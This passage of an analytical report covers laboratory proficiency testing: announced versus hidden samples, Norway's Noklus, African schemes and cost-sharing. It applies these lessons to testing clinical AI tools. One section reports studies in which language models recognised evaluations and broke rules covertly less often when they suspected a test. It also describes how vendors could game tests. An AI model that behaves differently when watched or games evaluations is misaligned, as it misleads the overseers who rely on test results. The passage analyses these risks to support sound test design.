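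When a weak office stops testing, its patients may still benefit if their samples go to a better laboratory. But 78% of the practices in the survey said sending patients elsewhere delayed diagnosis or treatment, and 45% said some patients had failed to get an ordered test in the past year. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, co-sponsored the survey and employed one of the two authors. Born and Thran also describe a government survey of 232 practices, which found none that had trouble getting tests done. If an office switches to waived tests instead, its patients depend on results that no outside body checks.

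Clinics with AI tools might respond the same way. If a compulsory scheme led the rural clinic to switch off its X-ray tool, the average score would improve, but whether patients were better off would depend on who read the X-rays at night instead.

Better instruments and chemicals would have raised scores too, and manufacturers would have improved many of them without PT. But PT may deserve some credit for those improvements. PT reports show which methods agree with one another and which are consistently off, and laboratories use the reports to choose equipment. According to Peterson and colleagues, a method that does badly tends to lose customers unless its manufacturer improves it. Similar pressure on developers could be one of the most useful effects of a shared scheme for AI, because a clinic with no expertise would benefit whenever a developer fixed a fault that other clinics' results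 had exposed.

Instruments are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the largest falls in Edson's figures were in bacterial cultures, which depend heavily on the person who grows and reads them. A more recent example is testing for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. *Global Performance of Human Papillomavirus Typing, Screening, and Evaluation* covers test panels that laboratories around the world analysed between 2008 and 2024. The share of result sets with no mistakes rose from 26% to 81%, and the share that came from commercial tests rose from 60% to 89%. But between 2017 and 2019 the share with no mistakes fell from 68% to 47%, although the use of commercial tests hardly changed. These are again scores on test samples, and they come from specialised laboratories.

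The last explanation, and the one the law's supporters hoped for, is that laboratories found and corrected faults through PT, which improved patients' results as well. Some direct evidence supports this. Peterson and colleagues cite a CAP study in which laboratory directors investigated repeated failures. Half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with the instrument or method, and the directors blamed the PT materials or forms for only 4.4% of the failures. A separate study of laboratories that had performed badly found that more than half had set their daily quality control limits wider than the manufacturer recommended. Correcting such faults improves the results of patients as well as those of PT samples.

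PT could probably find more of these faults if laboratories got their results sooner. Ehrmeyer and Laessig thought the delay was perhaps PT's biggest drawback, because programmes had up to 60 days to report and the cause of an error might be untraceable by then. In 2007, some laboratories were still analysing the next set of samples before they had the report on the last one. A computer could mark an AI tool's answers within seconds, but the organiser might have to hold back the results until the deadline so that early participants could not pass the answers on.

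### Errors on patients' samples

In 2006 the CDC set up a working group to find out how well PT was working. The group met in 2007, and Peterson and colleagues wrote its report. They had asked 79 organisations for comments and data, and 20 replied. They found no study clearly showing that taking part in PT reduces errors on patients' samples. Several of the group's members, including Edson, managed PT programmes and so had a strong reason to report such evidence if they knew of it.

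The members nevertheless believed, from long experience and many anecdotes, that PT works. They may be right, but the report calls it a "largely untested" assumption that a laboratory's PT results predict its performance on patients' samples. The CDC had been more confident in 1996, when it described PT as a useful indicator of accuracy on patients' samples, citing a 1993 study of tests for a single drug, the asthma medicine theophylline. Even if good PT scores do go with good work, that would not show that PT improved the work, since a well-run laboratory would do well on both.

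Doctors' offices failed more often than hospitals in 1994, and the small sites in PT ten years later failed much less often. Investigations of failed tests, at least in CAP's laboratories, uncovered real faults. It is reasonable to assume that PT made patients' results at small sites more accurate, because some of the faults it exposes must affect patients too, but none of these studies measured this, so the size of any effect is unknown.

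Part of the difficulty is that nobody had measured how accurate patients' results were beforehand. Westgard, a company that trains laboratory staff in quality control, wrote in its commentary on the report that without knowing the quality of testing, one cannot know whether PT has improved it. The government's database added to the difficulty because it recorded that a laboratory had failed but not why, so a failure caused by a typing error looked the same as one caused by a broken instrument.

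PT also covers only the analysis. A clinic can mislabel a patient's blood, leave it too long in a warm room, or send a correct result to the wrong doctor, and this usually won't affect its PT scores. Born and Thran mention a study of doctors' offices which suggested that better analysis might have come with more problems before and after it, such as in handling samples. If so, total errors could have stayed the same while the scores rose. A test of an AI tool would similarly miss errors made outside the tool, such as a clinic sending it the wrong patient's X-ray.

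The working group recommended a study that would follow the same hospitals, clinics and care homes for years and compare their proficiency testing results with their errors on patients' samples and with patients' outcomes. It also wanted laboratories that do only waived tests to join an outside scheme. If that scheme were proficiency testing, Congress would have to change the law.

A new scheme for AI could collect the missing evidence from the start. The organiser could measure each tool's errors on a sample of past patients before the first round, record the cause of every failure, and keep counting sites after they leave. If sites joined in stages, in random order, those still waiting would be the comparison group that the laboratories of 1994 lacked. These steps would be much harder to add once every clinic had joined.

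### Whether laboratories find it worth the money

In 2013, the CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories invited all 37,216 laboratories that were required to take part in PT to give their views on it, and received 769 usable answers, or about 2%. *Practices and Perceived Value of Proficiency Testing in Clinical Laboratories* (Earley, Astles and Breckenridge, 2017) reports that 65% considered PT clearly or somewhat worth its cost, while about 10% thought its cost somewhat outweighed its value.

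Most respondents used PT for more than satisfying inspectors. 86% used it to find problems in the analysis itself, most often with instruments, and 93% considered it important for showing that staff were competent. Among laboratories that CAP did not accredit, 77% bought some PT that the federal rules do not require. This is only limited evidence of confidence in PT, because 62% gave an accreditor's demands as one of their reasons, and 43% used it for the accuracy checks that the law requires twice a year for unlisted tests.

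About 15% of respondents also misunderstood the rules. They said that PT could be important for discovering that staff had sent a sample to the wrong outside laboratory for confirmation, but sending a PT sample to any outside laboratory for confirmation would be illegal PT referral.

The survey is least informative about the smallest sites. Doctors' offices made up half of the laboratories that did PT but only 24% of those that responded. About 185 offices answered, or 1% of those invited. Earley and colleagues suspect that the hospitals that answered, especially the accredited ones, were more favourable to PT than other laboratories. They also suggest that some laboratories may not have replied because they feared the regulator, and offices struggling with PT would have had the most to fear.

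## Experiments with announced and hidden test samples

Researchers can check whether a laboratory's score on a known test predicts the quality of its ordinary work by sending it the same material twice. The announced sample is labelled as a test, while the hidden one comes under an invented patient's name, so the staff handle it as routine work. If the laboratory does equally well on both, its announced scores are a fair guide to the results its patients get.

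Staff have several ways to do better on an announced sample. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001) reviewed the research for the US Department of Justice. It cites a 1988 survey which found that laboratories analysed proficiency testing (PT) samples more than once, gave them to a chosen analyst, ran them straight after calibrating the instrument, or waited until the method was working at its best. In another study, doctors' offices in one small area had evidently colluded. CLIA now forbids collusion and the referral of PT samples to another laboratory, and laboratories must declare that they gave the samples no special treatment. An inspector can hardly tell whether the declaration is true.

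### Urine, fungi and lead

In 1977, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues published an early federal comparison of announced and hidden samples in urine drug testing. In trials in 1973 and 1975, laboratories received one set of announced samples and an identical set that hospital administrators or doctors had passed off as patients' urine. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020) report in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* that 24 laboratories took part in one trial and 10 in the other. Wherever the results allowed a comparison, laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the announced samples. Hidden samples produced more false alarms than announced ones in the first trial and fewer in the second.

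Between 1973 and 1980, according to Peterson and Gaensslen, laboratories gave correct answers for 36–60% of the CDC's hidden urine samples, compared with 100% for announced ones. In another study, 13 laboratories each received 100 hidden samples per year from 1973 to 1981, and their results did not improve significantly, although methods had advanced. These findings are a reason for caution about the rising scores of doctors' offices after 1994, which all came from announced samples.

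*Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly and colleagues, 1999) compared how laboratories in New York State identified fungi in announced tests and in routine work. It used the answers of 188 laboratories in the state's announced programme from 1982 to 1994, and 88 of these laboratories' identifications of the same fungi in patients' specimens in 1989 and 1991. The announced results were consistent enough to predict error rates within the programme, but they were a poorer guide to routine work. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, a very common yeast, but laboratories made significantly more errors on patients' specimens for *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi. Part of the reason may be that the programme sent out ideal examples grown in the best conditions, so the gap does not prove that staff tried harder on the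 test.

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) avoided this problem in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* by sending laboratories samples from the same batches of blood twice, once openly and once disguised as patients' samples. They used up to 72 batches and up to 42 certified laboratories. A lead measurement was acceptable under the CLIA rules if it fell within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target value, whichever was greater. Laboratories got 4.5% of the announced samples wrong and 17.7% of the hidden ones. If errors on separate samples are independent, a laboratory with a 4.5% error rate would pass 98% of CLIA's five-sample testing events, and one with a 17.7% error rate would pass 78%.

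In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on hidden samples than on announced ones. Parsons and colleagues consider most of the differences clinically insignificant and unlikely to change whether a laboratory passes. That may be right for most laboratories, but seven of the 22 passed on announced samples and scored below the 80% pass mark on hidden ones, so their routine work would have failed.

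### Where the gap is large

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar pattern in laboratories that measure lead in dust and paint. The EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes how 12 customers put test samples into their ordinary batches. The laboratories had all passed an announced round with samples from the same source.

Peterson and Gaensslen describe other comparisons with much smaller gaps. A professional association tested urine laboratories with announced samples in 1987 and, after critics objected to that, with hidden ones in 1989. The US Army compared announced and hidden samples in its HIV testing, and the CDC compared nearly 7,000 pairs of HIV samples. The results look like this:

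| Material | Wrong or unacceptable when announced | Wrong or unacceptable when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine (CDC, 1973–1980) | 0% | 40–64% |
| Lead in blood (2001) | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| Lead in dust and paint (2001) | 0% | about 11% |
| Drugs in urine (professional association, 1987 and 1989) | 0.8% | 3% |
| HIV (US Army, 1988) | 0% | 0.4% |
| HIV (CDC, 1996) | 0.16% | 0.23% |

The EPA's laboratories analysed only one announced sample of each type, so luck may explain part of their perfect score. In the CDC's HIV study, the difference was 16 errors against 11, which could easily be due to chance.

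The gap between results on announced and hidden samples probably depends on how much the staff can affect the result. An HIV test follows fixed steps with a manufacturer's kit, so extra care adds little. There were few errors, and researchers traced many of them to cheaper, less sensitive kits. Laboratories testing urine for drugs had more choice of method. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) tested 50 commercial laboratories in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* and, like other researchers, suspected that less sensitive methods explained the worse results on hidden samples. A laboratory may choose a cheap method when the doctor has not asked for a particular one. Measuring traces of lead probably benefits from repeat runs and fresh calibration, and identifying a fungus takes judgement.

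Peterson and Gaensslen also credit better technology and higher standards for the small gaps that most studies have found since the late 1980s. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the blood lead study came later and errors were about four times as common on its hidden samples as on its announced ones.

### Why organisers rarely hide their samples

CLIA has never required hidden samples. A 1991 proposal in Congress to make them compulsory for forensic DNA laboratories rested on mistaken testimony that medical laboratories already had to analyse them. Federal workplace drug testing does require hidden samples. Mejia and colleagues report that 10% of American forensic laboratories used hidden tests in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002. The figure was 39% for federal laboratories and 5–8% for state, county and city ones.

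Hidden test samples are difficult to disguise. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, which runs hidden tests in most of its departments, an examiner spotted a fake piece of evidence because nobody would hold a crowbar the way its fingerprints suggested. Others noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat. Medical samples can also look manufactured, and somebody has to deliver them. *Novel methodology to assess sputum smear microscopy quality in private laboratories* describes how three actors in Karachi, with false names and prescriptions, took sputum samples to seven private laboratories and paid like any other customer.

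Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a hidden test of a DNA laboratory would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an announced one, and they cite an estimate of up to ten times for medical laboratories. One hidden test a year for each of about 150 DNA laboratories would have cost between $220,000 and $1.51 million. The tests also did not always work. A laboratory recognised one of the first ten invented cases that Peterson and Gaensslen's team sent out as a test, and two went unfinished because of a backlog and a misunderstanding with the police.

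An invented patient can also create false entries in real records. Thomas Hearn of the CDC explains in *Methodologies and Strategies in Laboratory Practice Research* (1995) that the agency rejected made-up samples for its HIV study partly because they could have disturbed the system that tracks the disease. Instead, its researchers collected two samples from each real patient. One went through normal testing, while a reference laboratory divided the other and sent part of it to the same testing laboratory as an announced sample. This avoided false records but made the study complex and expensive. Because errors were so rare, the CDC calculated that it needed 8,000 samples to detect a difference of half a percentage point.

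Hidden testing also raises questions of consent. The DNA laboratories had agreed that they might receive a disguised case, but some members of the project's advisory panel still worried about asking police officers to deceive the laboratories they work with. Officers may warn their friends at the laboratories. When patients provide the material, as in the HIV study, someone has to ask them for an extra sample. Small organisations may be especially hard to recruit. Many of the customers that EPA approached sent few samples or had few resources, so the agency paid for their tests.

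### Known cases and AI tools

Unlike laboratory staff, an AI tool for reading X-rays does not get tired or take more care on test day. With the same version and settings, it will normally produce the same output for the same image, whether the image comes from a patient or the scheme's organiser. But the people who build and run the tool can still raise its score.

If a scheme used the same fifty X-rays every year, a vendor could train its product on them. The product would then score close to 100% without being any better at reading other X-rays. This can also happen by accident if the cases get into a large training dataset, which is why developers try to keep test cases out of the training data. When a tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could also recognise the organiser's cases and send them to a better version of the tool.

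A deployer could change its tool's settings for the test. Suppose the rural clinic lowers the alarm threshold beforehand and raises it again afterwards, because staff cannot tolerate so many false alarms in ordinary work. If the test consists of forty X-rays of collapsed lungs and ten normal ones, a tool that flags every image scores 80%, the usual CLIA pass mark. The organiser would therefore need to mark missed cases and false alarms separately, and include many more normal X-rays.

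Language models pose a problem that laboratory instruments do not, because a model can sometimes tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may well have closed the gap.

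A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues looked for such a change by putting OpenAI's models in situations where they could secretly break rules or do badly on purpose. Training against this behaviour reduced its rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself made secret rule-breaking less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

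Neither study was about medical work, so they do not show that a model drafting a clinic's notes would do better on a test consultation than on a real one. But they give organisers another reason to make test material resemble the clinic's own. A scripted conversation without interruptions may be as easy to recognise as the neat handwriting in Houston.

### What the remedies would ask of a clinic

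The simplest remedy is to keep the cases secret. The clinic would only have to run them through its tool and return the answers. But anyone who receives an image file can copy it, unlike a laboratory sample, which is used up in testing. If the clinic's tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor has the cases after the first round. An organiser could keep them secret for longer by testing a copy of the tool on its own computers, but that would be product testing and would miss faults in the clinic's installation.

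If the organiser rotates the cases, memorising old ones no longer helps. The organiser could then publish them after each round so that clinics can study their mistakes. Rotation would require a steady supply of new cases, experts to establish the right answers, and permission to use patients' data. A clinic might have to contribute some X-rays and remove the patients' names, which is a burden for a site with no computer staff. Neither secrecy nor rotation would stop a clinic from changing its tool's threshold for the test. As a simple partial check, the tool could record its version and settings every day, so that the organiser could compare test days with others.

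Inserting disguised cases into routine work would catch such changes and faults in how staff respond to the tool. This method demands the most of a small clinic. In Houston, a quality division separate from the laboratory sections supplies the hidden cases, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. A clinic with five employees has no such division, and the only person who knows about the test may also be the one who answers the tool's alarms. Somebody would have to create a false patient, make sure nobody bills or treats that patient, and delete the record afterwards. At night, a false emergency could also take a nurse away from a real one.

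Sampling real outputs avoids the need to disguise test samples, because the organiser chooses X-rays that the tool has already processed. A specialist then reads them again without seeing the tool's answer. Peterson and Gaensslen's advisory panel preferred a similar approach for DNA laboratories. It thought that an outside review of completed cases could provide nearly the same information as hidden tests with much less trouble, and suggested five to ten cases per analyst per year as a possible number. The clinic would need to store the tool's original outputs, allow an outsider to see patients' images, and have a plan for telling a patient if the specialist finds something the clinic missed.

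This method can easily overlook serious misses because they are rare. Suppose the rural clinic takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year and its tool misses four of the twenty collapsed lungs. A specialist who re-reads 100 of the X-rays at random has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any of the four. The organiser could improve the odds by choosing X-rays of patients who came back within a few days or were later treated at a hospital for a collapsed lung, if the clinic can get those records.

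The methods can also be combined. The New York State Department of Health accepts hidden samples with known values, as well as split patients' samples, for the twice-yearly accuracy checks on unlisted tests. Parsons and colleagues suggest that even occasional hidden samples might discourage laboratories from giving announced ones special care. The most practical combination for a small clinic would probably be new announced cases in each round and a yearly review of past X-rays. The announced cases would include enough collapsed lungs to measure how many the tool misses, and the review would show whether the clinic used the same settings on its own patients.

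## Shared schemes for small sites in Norway and Africa

In the early 1990s, the Norwegian press repeatedly reported poor laboratory work in primary care. Assistants in doctors' offices did most of the testing, and few had laboratory training. In 1992 the Norwegian Medical Association, the national association of municipalities and the health ministry set up Noklus to improve this testing, according to Tidsskriftet, the medical association's journal. Noklus sends offices test samples, as American programmes do, but it also employs people who visit the offices and teach their staff.

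Taking part in Noklus is voluntary. Klinisk Biokemi i Norden's *NOKLUS* (2013) reports that the number of participants rose from 1,300 in 1993 to more than 2,900 in 2012, while the number of substances and other features tested grew from four to 53. Noklus now has about 3,600 participants. Fossum of Noklus reported in *Laboratoriearbeid på helsestasjoner* (2024) that they include 99% of Norway's general practices and 98% of its nursing homes. Many of these sites do only simple tests, which American law exempts from proficiency testing (PT).

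Price is probably one reason. General practitioners and private specialists pay nothing, because a quality fund covers their share. Nesje explains in an older article in Tidsskriftet that the medical association, the municipalities and the state all paid into the fund, and settled the amount each spring in the same talks that set doctors' fees. Other sites paid the full cost. A large nursing home paid about 15,000 kroner a year (roughly $2,600 at the time), according to Utposten (2012), a magazine for Norwegian general practitioners. Cost was the main reason nursing homes left, and Noklus was asking for central funding to keep them. Now 98% of nursing homes take part, so cost can no longer be driving many away.

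A leader and a representative steering committee run Noklus, with advice from expert groups. The medical association helps fund the scheme and has provided secretarial support, so the doctors whose offices Noklus checks have some influence over it. This creates a risk of capture, although doctors have less reason to weaken a scheme that exists to teach them than one that can close their laboratories.

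### Samples, visits and advice

Small sites get samples once or twice a year, which is less often than under CLIA. Noklus gives their results separate grades of "good", "acceptable" or "poor" for trueness (how close the results are to the correct value) and precision (how well repeated results agree). The two grades help locate a fault. An instrument that always reads 10% too high gets a poor grade for trueness and a good one for precision, whereas careless handling of samples tends to reduce precision.

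The advice comes from 55 laboratory advisers, who make up half of Noklus's 110 employees. They work from 22 hospitals around the country, according to *Point-of-care testing in primary healthcare*, by Gidske, Sandberg and colleagues. Each adviser looks after about 65 sites on average and can get to know them. They telephone the offices regularly, visit them, and keep a manual up to date. In 2011 they held 373 courses for 5,660 people and visited 57% of the participating health centres. Noklus has since extended the model to nurses who test patients at home. By the end of 2024, 587 home-care units had joined and 2,148 of their staff had attended local courses, according to *Prosjekt hjemmetjeneste*, by Skogvang and Hofsoy.

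Noklus also helps offices before they buy an instrument. With partners in Denmark and Sweden, it runs SKUP, which evaluates primary care equipment independently of the suppliers. Experienced laboratory staff carry out one part of each evaluation, and the instrument's intended users carry out the other. An office would want to know before buying an instrument that works well for experts whether it may work badly for a busy receptionist. An AI tool that developers had tested only with specialists could also work badly for other staff.

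Every office should also do its own checks by regularly running a control sample with a known value, but it was unclear how often. In a more recent project, Gidske and colleagues devised a points system for deciding. A test gets 2 or 4 points for the harm a wrong result could do, 1 to 4 for the complexity of the device, and 1 to 3 for how hard it is to use. A total of 10 or 11 means a control every day the test is in use, 7 to 9 every week, 5 or 6 every month, and 4 occasionally, for instance with each new batch of tests. The most common glucose device scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so offices should check it weekly. An office that runs more than fifty patient samples a week should check one step more often, and one that runs three or fewer a month should run a control before each patient.

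By this standard, many Norwegian offices checked too rarely. In 2019, 41% of those using the most common device for long-term blood sugar needed to run controls more often, as did 57% of those using the most common device for C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation. Experts at Noklus chose the points by consensus, and the study did not measure whether the new frequencies catch more errors. But a small clinic can follow such a rule without understanding the reasoning. A similar table would be useful for AI, because the rural clinic could look up whether to run a few known X-rays through its tool every day or every month.

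### Nine years of Norwegian results

The main study of results over time is *Effect of Participating in a Quality Improvement System over Time* (Bukve, Stavelin and Sandberg, 2016). It covers 19 rounds of point-of-care CRP, glucose and haemoglobin testing between 2006 and 2015, with an average of more than 2,100 participants per round for each test. Staff do point-of-care tests beside the patient on small devices. For all three tests, the share of participants with good results gradually rose, and the share with poor results fell.

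Bukve and colleagues then used a statistical model to find out what went with good performance. Five things did so independently of one another:

- the type of instrument
- the number of rounds in which the site had taken part
- running a control sample every week
- doing the test at least ten times a week
- having laboratory-trained staff do it.

The effect of past rounds is the best evidence that the scheme itself helps, because it remained after the model adjusted for better instruments. But it could also come from practice at handling test samples, or from careful offices staying in the scheme longest. The model could not separate the effect of the samples from that of the courses and visits, because sites received them as a package. Bukve and colleagues also work for Noklus. Almost every office in Norway takes part, which left no outside group for comparison. It also makes weak sites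 leaving the scheme a less likely explanation than in the United States, where many offices gave up testing after 1988.

The remaining factors describe the sites that most need help. An office that runs a test only a few times a week and has no trained staff is likely to perform worse than a busy one. It can't easily grow or hire a technician, but an adviser can persuade it to run a weekly control or replace a bad instrument.

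### Schemes with less money

The Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé (GRAS), a private research organisation in Burkina Faso, has to buy its tests from abroad. Diarra, Nébié and colleagues (2025), in *Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé (GRAS)*, describe how its laboratory joined a programme run by CAP in the United States and another in South Africa in 2020. The laboratory scored 100% in every round of blood-cell tests, averaged about 93% in chemistry, and never missed a malaria infection in the American samples.

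The laboratory's difficulties were mostly administrative. It had to register and pay each December for the following year, and because it registered late, it missed three of the fifteen American rounds for blood parasites. Two of these were in 2022, leaving about a year between American tests, though the South African rounds continued. Reports came back within two to four weeks, faster than many American laboratories got theirs in the 1990s. When chemistry results were poor, the laboratory mainly blamed technical problems and test material that did not suit its analysers. Unsuitable material may be a particular risk for sites that depend on a foreign organiser, which is likely to choose material for the instruments that most of its customers use.

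GRAS runs clinical trials, trains its staff every year, and had its fees paid throughout. Its example shows that a laboratory in a poor country can meet international standards if it has the money. But an ordinary clinic would have had more trouble overcoming the same obstacles.

Public hospitals in Ethiopia had much worse results. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* (Cherie, Deress and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,807 results from three large hospitals between 2020 and 2022. An international organiser supplied the samples by post through the national and regional public health institutes. The hospitals failed 40.3% of the tests in 2020, 36.3% in 2021 and 20.6% in 2022.

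The odds of failure were about six times as high where reagents (the chemicals a test needs) had run out, because a sample that a laboratory cannot test scores zero. Reporting a result without the proper unit of measurement raised the odds about sevenfold, because the organiser marks even a correct number as wrong if the unit is missing. Cherie and colleagues also suspect that some blood samples deteriorated in transit. The failure rate therefore combines several problems that need different remedies. Retraining technicians would not fix a reagent shortage, for example, and a result from a spoiled sample is not evidence of how well the laboratory performs.

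The odds of failure were also about seven times as high in laboratories that had taken no corrective action after earlier failures. The missing follow-up may not have caused the later failures, because a laboratory short of staff or supplies is likely both to fail more and to follow up less. But Cherie and colleagues report that staff and managers met after each round to discuss what had gone wrong, and cite these meetings as one reason for the improvement.

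### HIV tests in Zambia

Zambia's scheme had to reach much smaller sites. As HIV testing expanded, nurses and lay counsellors (people without medical training who advise patients and test them) took over most of the work from laboratory staff. In 2009 the national reference laboratory began sending each site five dried samples a year, which need no refrigeration and stay stable for at least a month. Mwangala, Musonda and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy in HIV Rapid Testing among Laboratory and Non-laboratory Personnel in Zambia*, analysed the first two rounds:

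| Who did the testing | Correct in 2009 | Correct in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lay counsellors | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| Nurses | 93.5% | 96.1% |
| Laboratory staff | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Others, such as doctors | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| All | 93.1% | 96.9% |

The 180 sites that took part in both rounds improved from 91.4% to 96.7%, so the rise did not come only from better sites joining. A team from the reference laboratory visited sites that had made any mistake, checked their supplies and technique, and gave advice. Mwangala and colleagues think these visits and more training may explain part of the improvement. Familiarity with the dried samples may also have contributed.

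Sites showed no sign of improvement on the hardest sample in each set, a weak positive that shows up only as a faint line on the test. The share of sites that reported it as negative, an error that would send an infected patient home untreated, was about 5% in both 2009 and 2010. The two samples may not have been equally faint, however.

Many sites also never returned their results. In 2009 the reference laboratory sent samples to 550 sites through district health offices, and only 51% replied. The next year it used the national courier and partner organisations, and 72% of 680 sites replied. Some remote sites had not received the samples, or could not get their answers back in time. The 2010 results covered fewer than a third of the country's 1,689 registered sites. Mwangala and colleagues expect that the sites with the worst problems were among those missing from the results, which would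 make the reported accuracy too high. They calculate that even at that accuracy, three million tests would give nearly 100,000 people a wrong result.

With only one round a year, a fault can also continue for a long time. In interviews for *Task-Shifting and Quality of HIV Testing Services* (Mwangala, Moland and colleagues, 2015), 16 people who carried out HIV tests at the national teaching hospital in Lusaka described what happened between rounds. When the proper fluid for a test ran out, some used salt water or the fluid from another brand of test. A few laboratory workers had reported patients as HIV-positive after one test because the kits for the confirmatory test were missing. Most had never had refresher training or a visit from their trainer, and supervisory visits were rare because the programme lacked staff and money. The reference laboratory is in the same hospital, so if its experts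 seldom reached colleagues in neighbouring departments, they are unlikely to have supported distant clinics well.

A large trial in Zambia and South Africa had more resources and followed up every failure, but follow-up is of little use if the proficiency test samples do not reveal the fault. Between 94% and 98% of the trial's HIV testers passed their proficiency tests, and anyone who failed had to retrain and pass a new one before testing patients again. *Understanding low sensitivity of community-based HIV rapid testing*, which reports these figures, is about why the trial's tests still missed more infected people in the field than they should have.

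### Help after a poor result

A small site can find a poor score hard to interpret. Buchta and colleagues point out that people who do point-of-care tests outside hospitals may have no competent contact except the manufacturer and the scheme's organiser. The manufacturer has a reason to blame the user, whereas the organiser can compare the site with others that use the same device. Stavelin and Sandberg, in *Essential aspects of external quality assurance for point-of-care testing*, also ask organisers to help and guide such users when they need it. Both work at Noklus and contributed to Buchta and colleagues' series, so the two papers' agreement is not independent.

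Suppose the rural clinic's X-ray tool misses four of ten small lung collapses in a test round. If the clinic were told only that it had failed, it would probably contact the vendor. An adviser who knew that twenty other clinics had passed with the same product would first ask about the alarm threshold, and might solve the problem in one phone call. If most of the twenty had failed too, the adviser could warn them all and raise the problem with the vendor on their behalf.

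The evidence that advice works is suggestive at best. Buchta and colleagues cite a review which concluded that quality management with support from laboratory professionals improves patients' point-of-care results. Sites improved in Norway, Ethiopia and Zambia, where someone followed up at least some poor results, but none of the three studies compared sites that received advice with similar sites that received only a score. Evidence that EQA itself improves patients' care is also limited, but in a later part of the series Buchta and colleagues cite one study suggesting how much a failing laboratory can matter. Using EQA data, it estimated that laboratories that failed would wrongly rule a certain type of heart attack in or out 2% of the time, compared with 0.0001% for those that passed. The medical guideline allows up to 1%. Finding failing laboratories is therefore worthwhile, but patients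 benefit only if somebody then helps them improve.

### The arithmetic of sharing

A scheme has some costs that do not depend on how many sites join, such as collecting the test cases and paying experts to establish the right answers. Others, such as delivery and reports, arise for every site. If F is the yearly fixed cost, n the number of sites and c the cost of serving one more site, then

cost per site = F/n + c

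With invented figures of F = $400,000 and c = $300, this gives:

| Number of sites | Share of the fixed cost | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20,000 | $20,300 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $4,300 |
| 500 | $800 | $1,100 |
| 2,000 | $200 | $500 |
| 3,600 (as many as Noklus) | $111 | $411 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few hundred sites. Going from 20 sites to 500 cuts the cost per site by more than $19,000, while going from 2,000 to 3,600 cuts it by only $89. If clinics can pay at most $1,000 a year, the scheme needs F/(1,000 − c), or 572 sites, to break even. Until then, someone else has to cover the loss, which would be $386,000 a year with 20 sites.

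By the same formula, if half of 100 sites leave, the price for each remaining site rises from $4,300 to $8,300, which may drive out more of them. A scheme that relies on fees could collapse this way even if every site found it useful. Buchta and colleagues report that networks of EQA organisers buy test material together. This can reduce F, and a small country could also share cases with its neighbours.

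Variety among the sites raises the fixed cost, F. If clinics use four kinds of scanner and each kind needs its own set of X-rays, F might be $1.6 million instead of $400,000, and 2,000 sites would pay $1,100 each. The organiser would then have to choose between a cheap test that suits some clinics badly and a more expensive one that resembles their real work.

Advice, by contrast, hardly gets cheaper when sites share it. If an adviser costs $90,000 a year and looks after 65 sites, as in Norway, advice adds about $1,400 per site. That figure is the same at 2,000 sites as at 200, because every further 65 sites need another adviser. At 2,000 sites, the total would be nearly $1,900 per site, almost three-quarters of it for advice. An organiser short of money would be tempted to cut the advisers first and keep sending samples, but sites with no expertise of their own would then receive scores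 they could not act on.

### Who could pay

In the United States, participants' fees cover nearly all of the costs. An organiser funded this way has good reason to send prompt and useful reports, but is also tempted to be lenient. The fees may also lead the poorest sites to leave even if they are satisfied, as some Norwegian nursing homes did.

Health insurers might want a stricter scheme, since they pay for repeated tests and for treatment that follows a wrong result. An insurer could also refuse to pay for tests at sites that do not take part. But if it saw each site's scores and used them to set payments, staff would have more reason to give test samples special care. In a country with several insurers, each would prefer to let the others pay for the scheme, because a clinic that improves its work does so for all its patients, so the insurers would probably have to fund it jointly. Norway's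 fund avoided a similar problem because doctors and public authorities agreed on its size together and no single payer could benefit by staying out.

A government can pay for remote clinics that cannot afford the fee, and including every site lowers the average cost. But government funding depends on a yearly budget, and a ministry that has to save money can cut site visits and still report that the scheme is running, because samples and scores are easier to count than visits. Zambia's programme kept its annual test, but its staff rarely visited sites. A government that also owns the clinics may not want the public to see how many fail.

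Suppliers have the money to fund EQA and some reason to do so. Buchta and colleagues note that European rules require manufacturers to monitor how their products perform after sale, and that EQA results can contribute to this. But a supplier that pays the organiser directly would prefer easy cases and no published comparison with competitors. If a separate body collected a compulsory levy from all suppliers and passed it to the organiser, no supplier could reward the organiser for being lenient. Suppliers would presumably raise their prices in response, so clinics would still bear part of the cost.

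The payers could also split the bill as the formula does, with public money or a levy covering F and each site paying only the $300 it costs to serve, whether 20 sites joined or 2,000. New schemes could then start small, and no site would have to pay more because another had left. The advisers would still need their own budget, which would have to grow with the number of sites.

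## Who pays the examiner: a Baltimore hospital and an experiment in Gujarat

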